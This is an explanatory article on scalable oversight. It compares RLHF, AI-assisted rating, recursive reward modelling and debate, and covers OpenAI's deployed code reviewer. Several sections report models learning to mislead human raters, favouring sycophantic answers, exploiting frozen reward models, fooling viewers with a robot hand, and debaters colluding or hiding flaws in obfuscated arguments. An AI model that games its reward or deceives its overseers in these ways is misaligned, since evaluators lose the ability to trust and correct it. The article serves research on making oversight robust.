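# AI-assisted human evaluation in practice, compared with recursive reward modelling and debate

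## How human judgement trains AI models, and where it fails

In AI-assisted human evaluation, a person judges an AI model's output with help from another AI model. The second model might list suspected errors or pick out the passages of a source that bear on a claim. Developers use human judgements of model outputs to both test and train their models, so a model can learn to make errors that the judges cannot detect.

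Two proposals address this problem for work that people cannot check unaided. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) described recursive reward modelling, in which each trained system helps people train the next, more capable one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two models argue before a human judge. Both build on the usual way of training a model from human judgement.

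### From comparisons to a trained model

The ordinary way to train AI models on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that its behaviour earns more of some numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to say which clip was better. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers had no ready-made reward.

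With language models the procedure has three stages, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows:

1. People compare outputs. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model. This is a second model that takes an answer and returns a number, and they adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices.
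3. Developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In practice they repeat the cycle. They use a reward model because human time is expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), training the InstructGPT models took only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and people preferred them to a pretrained model a hundred times larger.

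The second stage rests on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards whose predicted chances come as close as possible to the recorded choices. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted difference is therefore the log-odds of the raters' preference:

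$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Correctness appears nowhere in this. It enters only through the raters, to the extent that they notice it and care about it.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a program that totals a shop's orders between two dates. One answer is short and tidy but omits the last day's orders. The other is longer and correct. If 70% of raters miss the bug and prefer the tidy program, while 30% spot it and choose the correct one, the fitted reward is higher for the flawed program by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

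The third stage makes the problem worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this stage, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. For the shop program, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by $(0.7/0.3)^{\beta}$. If the model chose between only these two programs and wrote the flawed one 20% of the time before training, it would write it about 37% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 58% at $\beta = 2$ and 95% at $\beta = 5$. When training pushes hard enough, a 70/30 split among raters therefore produces a model that is wrong nearly always, rather than 70% of the time.

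Real training only approximates this, because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. A real prompt also has a vast number of possible answers, so the outcome depends, at least under light training pressure, on whether flawed answers get a higher average reward than sound ones. Shapira and colleagues show that a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject a flawed answer can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer one. So even if most raters prefer the flawed answer in most comparisons, that is not quite enough to guarantee the bad outcome.

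Reward models sometimes favour sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each of a set of prompts in which the user voices a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had earned the higher average reward, and rarer on the others. Selecting for reward therefore reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts, which fits the ordinary experience that RLHF improves models. However, the experiment used finished reward models, so tracing the bias back to the raters is an inference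 from the theory, supported by earlier findings that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose instead that every rater in the invented example can see the bug, but each carelessly picks the wrong program 30% of the time, independently of the others. The fitted difference is again 0.85, but now in favour of the correct program. Carelessness has weakened the signal without reversing it, so training amplifies the right answer.

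Adding raters also reduces errors when the raters are careless, but increases them when most raters share a blind spot. A majority vote of three careless raters is wrong about 22% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 8%. When 70% of raters share the blind spot, the error rate rises from about 78% with three raters to about 92% with eleven. Training the reward model on every comparison instead of on majority votes does not solve this, since more comparisons only make its estimate settle more firmly at 0.85 in favour of the flaw. Irving and colleagues described this limit in 2018, writing that a system trained directly on people's answers cannot surpass them "except by removing unsystematic errors".

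Correcting for random mistakes can make the effect of shared mistakes worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which is a sensible allowance for slips. With the 70/30 split over the shop program, this correction raises the fitted difference from 0.85 to about 0.96 in favour of the flawed program, because it treats some of the 30% of dissenting votes as noise, although they came from the raters who had found the bug.

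Real raters make both kinds of mistake. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting removed some of the error, but much of it came from many raters getting the same sentences wrong.

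Casper and colleagues attribute the errors that raters share to common misconceptions, cognitive biases, and instructions that nudge every rater towards evasive answers. Sometimes raters also lack the view they need. In one case the paper cites, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. Casper and colleagues think lapses of attention can be addressed within RLHF, but they call two other problems fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method other than RLHF. The first is that people judge hard tasks badly even with ample time, and the second is that models can exploit the gap between what is good and what people approve of.

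Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a case similar to the shop program. In a pilot, they found that people checked programs mainly by writing a couple of simple tests. They then trained a small coding model against an automatic stand-in for such a rater, which rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Afterwards, students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs from before this training and 47.9% of those from after it, while the share of the model's programs that were correct barely rose. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

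The coding reward was built by hand to imitate raters, but a reward model fitted to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, had a similar effect on questions about long texts. Approval of wrong answers to those questions rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When Wen and colleagues trained against actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward was the cause. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small by present standards and the raters had limited time, but its direction is what we would expect from the formula.

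### Where an AI model can enter the judging

If the problem is what raters can see, an obvious remedy is to show them more or to replace them. This gives three arrangements, which differ in who or what supplies the preference used in the formula.

In plain RLHF, an unaided rater reads the two programs and chooses between them. According to OpenAI's 2022 post, the method's basic limitation is that it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the system does.

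In AI-assisted evaluation, a model helps the rater, but a person still makes the final judgement. The rater might see a note beside the tidy program that its loop stops one day early. That note could reverse the raters' 70/30 split, and the reward with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) suggests that raters do need such help. Its critic model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The new danger is over-reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

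If raters relied too much on AI help, they would make the same errors as each other instead of scattered ones, and there are signs of this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a model got wrong on its own. Panels of three unaided raters were right on about 36% of them, and panels with AI help on about 21%. The researchers describe the comparison as observational, so it does not establish that the help caused the lower accuracy.

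With AI feedback, a model's judgement replaces a human's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, kept human raters for helpfulness, and left the rest of the RLHF pipeline unchanged, so preferences translate into rewards in the same way. A review, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), reports that human feedback is commonly described as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. However, human feedback is also biased where raters share a blind spot. The consistency of AI feedback helps when the judge is right, but it also amplifies the judge's errors. For example, a model judge that prefers the buggy program 99 times in 100 produces a reward difference of about 4.6 in favour of the bug, more than five times what the human raters produced.

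Researchers call methods meant to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight". Google DeepMind's researchers call them "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean supervising a large number of outputs, as Jain and colleagues explain. Recursive reward modelling and debate are proposals for scalable oversight. AI-assisted evaluation is easily mistaken for either, since in all three a model helps a person judge another model's work.

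OpenAI's post shows how these methods can be confused. It describes the company's main direction as "based on" recursive reward modelling, but its examples each use a single layer of help: a model that summarises chapters so that raters can judge the summary of a whole book, one that finds quotations and links for checking facts, and one that criticises its own outputs, which raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average. In recursive reward modelling, developers train a more capable system on the aided judgements, use that system to help judge the next, and repeat the process. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow along the way. Debate requires an opponent rewarded in training for exposing the other side's errors, which a lone critic does not have. Developers may also use an assisted rating only in a test score, not in training.

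A developer that has implemented neither recursive reward modelling nor debate can still truthfully report that AI helps its raters. How much of these 2018 proposals exists in practice, and what can we conclude from that part?

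## What recursive reward modelling and debate require

Both 2018 proposals are meant to improve the human judgements used to train a model, but neither team tested its method on language models with human judges. They are therefore mainly designs that work only if certain assumptions hold.

### A series of assistants

Leike and colleagues were concerned with work whose results a person cannot judge by looking at them, such as machine code, the structure of a folded protein, or a new gene in an ecosystem, where the effects appear only later. Their procedure runs as follows:

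1. Developers train a first agent, $A_1$, on plain human feedback. People judge its outputs unaided.
2. $A_1$ helps people judge the outputs of a second agent, $A_2$, and developers train $A_2$ on these aided judgements.
3. $A_2$ helps people judge $A_3$, and so on. At step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps with the judgements that train $A_k$.

The help could be summarising large amounts of data, supplying background information, solving a sub-problem that the person has separated out, or interpreting what goes on inside $A_k$. Developers train $A_{k-1}$ specifically to give this help. The scheme can scale only if helping to judge $A_k$ is a simpler and narrower task than the one $A_k$ performs. Leike and colleagues present the agents one after another for clarity, but they suggest that in practice developers might train them all together, and that the agents could even be copies of one model.

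The main example in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole novel before giving a single reward, which is far too slow. Assistants could help by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and grammar, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these tasks, so they can also judge whether an assistant has done them well. Plain reward modelling is therefore enough to train the assistants.

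Another example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. The assistant reviews the paper, checking that the experiments were sound and that the paper is clear, new and faithful to the results. Leike and colleagues point out that human peer reviewers do this routinely, although writing an excellent paper takes rare skill. Checking an experiment is still much more work than checking spelling, so the reviewing agent may well need a helper of its own, which is the situation the recursion is for.

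### What has to be true for the series to work

One of the two assumptions Leike and colleagues state is that a model can learn what users intend, accurately enough, from data. They find this plausible because most people manage to learn each other's intentions, and because machine learning models have already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog, from labelled examples. In the shop example, however, the reward model learned the raters' choices well and still favoured the bug, because those choices did not match what the raters wanted. Recursive reward modelling is meant to bring raters' choices closer to what they want.

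The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Without it, a helper would have to be about as capable as the agent it helps to judge, and people could never work up from simple agents to powerful ones. Leike and colleagues name questions with a yes-or-no answer as an exception. If someone asks whether a program is secure and the agent answers "yes", checking that answer takes as much work as finding it. They think the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

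The person must also divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, training can push the new agent in any direction on that aspect. Suppose the assistants for the novel cover plot, grammar, character and prose, but none looks for plagiarism. An agent that copied chapters from a published novel would earn a high reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and a simpler agent could point out omissions. That may help, but the simpler agent would have to notice what is missing, which could be harder than judging what is there.

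Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent adds 2 percentage points of new error to what it inherits from its helper. If it inherits half of the helper's error, the total never exceeds 4%. If it inherits one and a half times the helper's error, the total reaches about 26% by the fifth agent. Leike and colleagues hope that developers can reduce errors, for example by using several agents at once or by training agents to search for them. If the error stays bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole series is safe: people can train the first agent safely, and each safe agent is enough to train a safe successor. The 2018 paper does not establish the second claim, and only experiments with repeated assistance could show whether it holds in practice.

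People also have to keep judging outputs during training, even with assistants' help, so that the reward model can be corrected when the agent learns to exploit it. Leike and colleagues call such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They reproduce an earlier result in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

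They describe the proposal as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modelling scales, and they warn that carrying it out might not achieve alignment. They leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow.

Recursive reward modelling is a version of iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for a model to answer, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) presents recursive reward modelling as amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. Irving and colleagues report that they arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better.

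### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, two agents and a judge play a game with five parts:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

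The judge might be instructed to pick the agent that made the most useful true statement. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a reward model trained on human verdicts to judge most of the debates. After training, developers can use the agents' stated answers without running the argument that would follow. Debate is therefore mainly a way of training a model to give good answers, although a person could also use a debate to examine a particular answer.

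The debate can stay short because the agents do not list every consideration. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or average temperatures. If both agents choose their strongest available reply at each turn, one line of argument gives evidence about all the arguments they could have made. An agent that abandons its line of argument, for example by suddenly suggesting Hawaii, loses.

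All this depends on a central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope for three further results if it is true:

- At equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
- Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can get close to that equilibrium.
- The resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

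They treat the central claim as something to test in each setting. Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether honest and helpful strategies win, and points out that some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, an argument with many parts gives an opponent more places to attack.

The game also needs evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger liar could say things that its opponent cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides solves this problem, but it is harder to guarantee that training will work. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. They also acknowledge that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. Rewarding both agents when both seem honest, in an attempt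 to make training safer, could lead them to collude on a consistent falsehood that neither has a reason to expose.

The judge may be the weakest part of a debate. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on facts that both agents accept but the judge does not. A debate also follows a single line of argument, but some questions require weighing many pieces of evidence at once. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure this works in general. They also suggest that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can defend the admission against its opponent.

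### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support their optimism with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems demand. They replace the human judge with a simple algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters, by contrast, have unlimited computing power. Which problems the judge can settle then depends on how much of an argument it hears:

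| What the judge gets | Formula | Problems it can settle | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question $q$ alone | $H(q)$ | P | Learning from people's own answers |
| A proposed answer $x$ | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP | Reinforcement learning from judgements |
| An answer $x$ and an objection $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | A two-round game |
| A longer exchange, with as many rounds as the question needs | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | Debate |

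The symbol $\exists x$ means "there is some $x$" and $\forall y$ means "for every $y$". The formula with one objection is true when Alice has an answer that no objection from Bob can refute. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A standard NP problem is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a route, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

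Leike and colleagues apply the same analogy to recursive reward modelling, where $A_2$ proposes a result $x$, $A_1$ responds with help $y$, and each further level adds another quantifier. They also cite the widespread belief that P and NP differ as support for their assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing one. That belief supports the idea that some tasks are like this, but it gives little reason to think that a person can reliably judge a novel or a research paper, because there is no exact procedure for checking either.

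Counting prime numbers shows how a long exchange can help a weak judge. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to say how her total divides between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where he says her count is wrong. They then repeat this with the half he picked:

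| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the total above it, and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but because her counts must add up, a false total always leaves a false count in at least one half. If she had answered six and given true counts for each half, every challenge by Bob would have ended at a number she was right about.

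Each round halves the range. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, 20 rounds for about a million, and 100 rounds for $2^{100}$, a range that no computer could search number by number. The judge's work grows only with the number of rounds, so someone who can add and can test a single number could supervise a count far beyond their own ability.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The theory guarantees this by giving him unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. Later proofs cover debaters with limited power, who may face an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither the honest debater nor the judge can feasibly find. The 2018 theory also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies, and they give a case where the halving method fails. If the debate is about a simulation with random events, Alice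 can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob with no single false step to point to.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The only experimental results in the debate paper come from a game with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to name the digit in an image from a few randomly chosen non-blank pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 48.2% with 4.

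In the game, both debaters saw the whole image. One, the honest debater, had to claim the correct digit, and the other had to claim a wrong one. They announced their digits and then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, for a total of 6 or 4. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the debaters revealed 6 pixels and on 85.2% when they revealed 4.

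These rises, from 59.4% to 88.9% and from 48.2% to 85.2%, are partly due to the debate narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two. The rules also disadvantaged the honest debater in one respect, since the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one of them to succeed. A second version of the game allows a cleaner comparison because the judge still chose among all ten digits. The liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge was wrong. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4, so the gains over random pixels were 15.0 and 11.5 percentage points. Irving and colleagues consider the version with announced digits closer to real debate, where an agent has to stand by its answer.

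The experiment shows that pixels chosen by two opponents help a weak judge more than pixels chosen at random. The result is weak evidence about human judges, because the judge was a network with no prior beliefs to defend and no long argument to follow. The liar could also mislead only by selecting pixels, not by making false statements about the image, so the game hardly tested whether a lie is harder to tell than to refute.

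A search program chose each of the debaters' moves by trying 10,000 continuations against the same network it had to convince, so the debaters did not learn to play either. Irving and colleagues had also decided in advance which side would be honest. The experiment therefore measured how often the honest side wins when both sides play well, without testing whether agents would learn to be honest on their own during training.

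Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a similar game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters argued in ordinary language, and each could reveal one pixel to a human judge. After informal play, the researchers reported that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, but they left formal experiments to others.

### One security flaw under four arrangements

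A small programming task makes the methods easier to compare. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people a set of security-related programming problems. One was to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. Overall, participants with an AI assistant typically wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. They were writing code rather than judging it, but the same false confidence would be just as harmful in a rater.

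OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes a flawed solution to this problem by ChatGPT. The function works out the full path of the requested file and refuses it unless the path starts with the characters `/safedir`. This check also accepts files in some neighbouring folders, such as `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, because their paths start with the same characters. Someone could also place a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to another file, inside `/safedir`. The link's own path passes the check, but opening it opens a file somewhere else.

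#### An unaided rater

A rater working alone might test the function on one file inside the folder, which it opens, and one system file outside it, which it blocks. The code is tidy and passes both tests, so the rater approves it. Raters in the pilot by Wen and colleagues checked programs with a couple of simple tests. Raters who did the same here would miss both holes, and training would then reward the flawed check.

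#### One critic

CriticGPT, the critic model that OpenAI built from GPT-4, generated a comment that the check was insecure because of both similarly named folders and symbolic links. The comment included advice to use Python's `commonpath` function or a more robust method. A rater can confirm the folder-name problem just by comparing the two paths.

However, the advice would fix only one of the two holes. `commonpath` compares whole folder names, so it would reject the neighbouring folder, but it does not follow links. A rater who trusted the comment completely might therefore approve a revised program that still had the second hole.

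To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues mostly had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of that code. The contractors knew what a good critique should mention because they had planted the bugs. This makes evaluation easier than production, but it covers only the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they do not know when a further step would be appropriate.

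#### A second recursive step

In a hypothetical continuation, developers add a helper for the people who rate the critiques. They first train a small agent, $A_1$, to turn a claim about a program into a demonstration that a person can run. People can judge $A_1$'s work without help, because they can see whether the demonstration opens the forbidden file.

$A_1$ then helps people rate the critiques that $A_2$ writes. When $A_2$ recommends `commonpath`, $A_1$ creates a link inside `/safedir` and uses the corrected function to open a file outside the folder. The rater sees that the advice was incomplete and gives it a lower rating, so $A_2$ learns to recommend that the program follow any links before it checks the path. Finally, $A_2$ helps people rate the programs that $A_3$ writes.

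In this series, each agent's task is narrower than the task it helps to judge, but problems remain open. If $A_1$ never tries symbolic links, the critic can keep giving incomplete advice, and the programmer will learn to write code with the same gap.

#### A debate

Two debaters consider whether ChatGPT's function can open a file outside `/safedir`. Alice says no and Bob says yes. Bob points out that the function will open `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, because the path starts with `/safedir`. Alice can truthfully reply that the function blocks the common trick of using `../` to leave a folder, but this does not answer Bob's example. The judge compares a few characters and declares Bob the winner, without needing to know Python. If training works as hoped, Alice learns to answer yes as well.

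An opponent is also useful when the criticism is wrong. Suppose a critic claimed that `../` would get past the check. A rater who heard only from that critic might believe it. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug. In a debate, Alice could win by showing the line of code that removes `../` from the path.

Symbolic links are harder to debate because the judge cannot tell from the code alone whether `commonpath` follows them, so the debaters could contradict each other. To settle this, the judge would need Python's documentation or a test run that neither debater could fake. Irving and colleagues set the same condition for debate in general. Debaters may reveal pieces of evidence that is too large to show in full, but debate works only if they cannot fake those pieces. If neither debater knows about symbolic links, neither will raise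 the hole.

### A checklist for judging a deployment

Six conditions distinguish a single critic, recursive reward modelling and debate. Recursive reward modelling needs all of them except trained opponents, and debate needs all of them except a repeated step with a new helper.

1. A model helps a human judge. The person sees the help and makes the final decision. If a model makes the decision instead, the method is AI feedback.

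2. The helper learned from feedback about its help. Contractors rated CriticGPT's critiques, for example, and in debate the judge's verdicts do the same job. A general chatbot that a developer has merely prompted to list errors does not qualify.

3. The assisted judgements train the next model. Judgements that developers use only to test a finished model or to audit old data do not count. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling for RLHF, which is a statement about work in progress rather than a result.

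4. Developers repeat the step with a new helper. A model trained on assisted judgements has to help people judge a further model. Replacing an old critic with a better one is not enough if people trained both critics unaided.

5. For debate, developers train opponents against each other. Asking two existing models to argue in front of a judge may be useful, but it does not test whether training leads to honesty.

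6. The method works where the person could not have checked the answer unaided. If the rater could have found the flaw with another ten minutes, the help saves time but does not extend human supervision. This is hard to demonstrate, because somebody has to know the right answer in order to score the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest hiding information from the judge, so that the debaters know more instead of thinking better. That makes an experiment possible, but a person who has not seen a piece of evidence may be much easier to help than one who could not understand it.

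## What AI developers have put into use

OpenAI's code reviewer is the clearest public example of a model helping people judge AI output in everyday work. By late 2025 it checked every proposed change to the company's code, and the people who wrote the changes decided how to respond to its comments. In its accounts of the reviewer, OpenAI does not report using those decisions to train its next model. When the company describes how it trains and tests models, it mostly describes automated judges, with people writing the rules or investigating the cases that a model flags.

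Nearly all of this evidence is OpenAI's description of its own practice, and some of it concerns plans the company may not have carried out.

### Help for the people who rate ChatGPT

In August 2022 OpenAI described RLHF as its main technique for aligning its deployed language models, and AI-assisted evaluation as research. One reason assistance could wait, it said, was that most of the tasks customers brought to its models were not very hard for people to supervise. OpenAI expected supervision to become harder, and thought the best way to learn how to make assistance work was to start building assistants. It warned that assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

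By June 2024, ChatGPT's mistakes had become so subtle that the people rating its answers often struggled to spot them. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT that month, it wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" similar models into its RLHF labelling, and that it planned to scale the work up and put it into practice. If OpenAI completed this, raters now see a critique while they compare ChatGPT's answers, which would meet the first three conditions on the checklist.

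A web search for later confirmation returns only coverage of the announcement. OpenAI may have finished the integration without publishing anything about it, or abandoned it.

One later remark weakly supports the second possibility. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", because it was built for simpler tasks. Maja Trębacz also co-wrote the 2024 announcement, so she was well placed to know. But she and her colleagues were explaining why working engineers needed a different tool, and a critic too limited for that job might still have helped paid raters with short answers.

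The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model of that year, also does not state whether human raters had help from AI. Its chapter on data and training describes how reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not mention human raters or any help for them. The safety overview attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", without explaining there who or what does the grading. A system card is mainly a report on safety tests, so omissions from its short chapter on training are weak evidence of how the model was trained.

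Google DeepMind has published a detailed study of help for raters, but the study does not show that the company's own raters get such help. Jain and colleagues tested their fact-checking assistant on people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They suggest that developers could use the findings directly to improve factuality evaluations. Their design also gives people a smaller role than plain assistance does, because an AI rater judges a sentence alone when its confidence is high. Human raters get only the low-confidence sentences, which were 280 of the 1,918 in this study.

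### A reviewer for working engineers

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the program. OpenAI trained a model to review these requests as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, versions of its models for programming. A review proceeds as follows:

1. A person or a coding agent submits a change.
2. The reviewer examines the changed lines, searches the rest of the repository (the full collection of the project's files), and can run code to test a suspicion.
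3. It posts comments about any problems it considers worth raising.
4. The author of the change decides whether to act on them.

Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is faster, but many errors arise from how a change interacts with code elsewhere. For example, a programmer might change a function to return a shop's daily total in pence instead of pounds. The new lines are correct on their own, but the invoice-printing program in another file still treats the total as pounds and will charge customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines cannot detect this error, but one with access to the repository can find every place that uses the function and run the invoice program.

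Trębacz and colleagues compared the two arrangements by having people evaluate reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training for code review improved the results further.

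#### Why the reviewer stays quiet about some bugs

OpenAI chose to accept some missed bugs in exchange for fewer mistaken comments, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that fixing a real problem avoids, $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the cost of a person verifying the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further damage if it is wrong. Suppose that catching a certain bug would save two hours, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. The comment is then worth posting only if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. A comment about a typing error that would save one minute is not worth posting even if it is certainly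 right.

This rule is sensible for a tool that people can ignore, but a safety check might need a different one. If a bug could cause a disaster, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is so large that even an unlikely suspicion is worth reporting under the formula. But the reviewer has to recognise that the stakes are high, and everyday users will mostly judge it on ordinary bugs. OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance with written instructions, from reporting only critical errors to reporting as many findings as possible.

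#### What the positive reactions measure

Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk with the same title, published on 30 November, that the model reviewed all pull requests in OpenAI's internal repositories. According to the written report, published a day later, over 80% of reactions to the model's comments were positive, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. As of October 2025, the system also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

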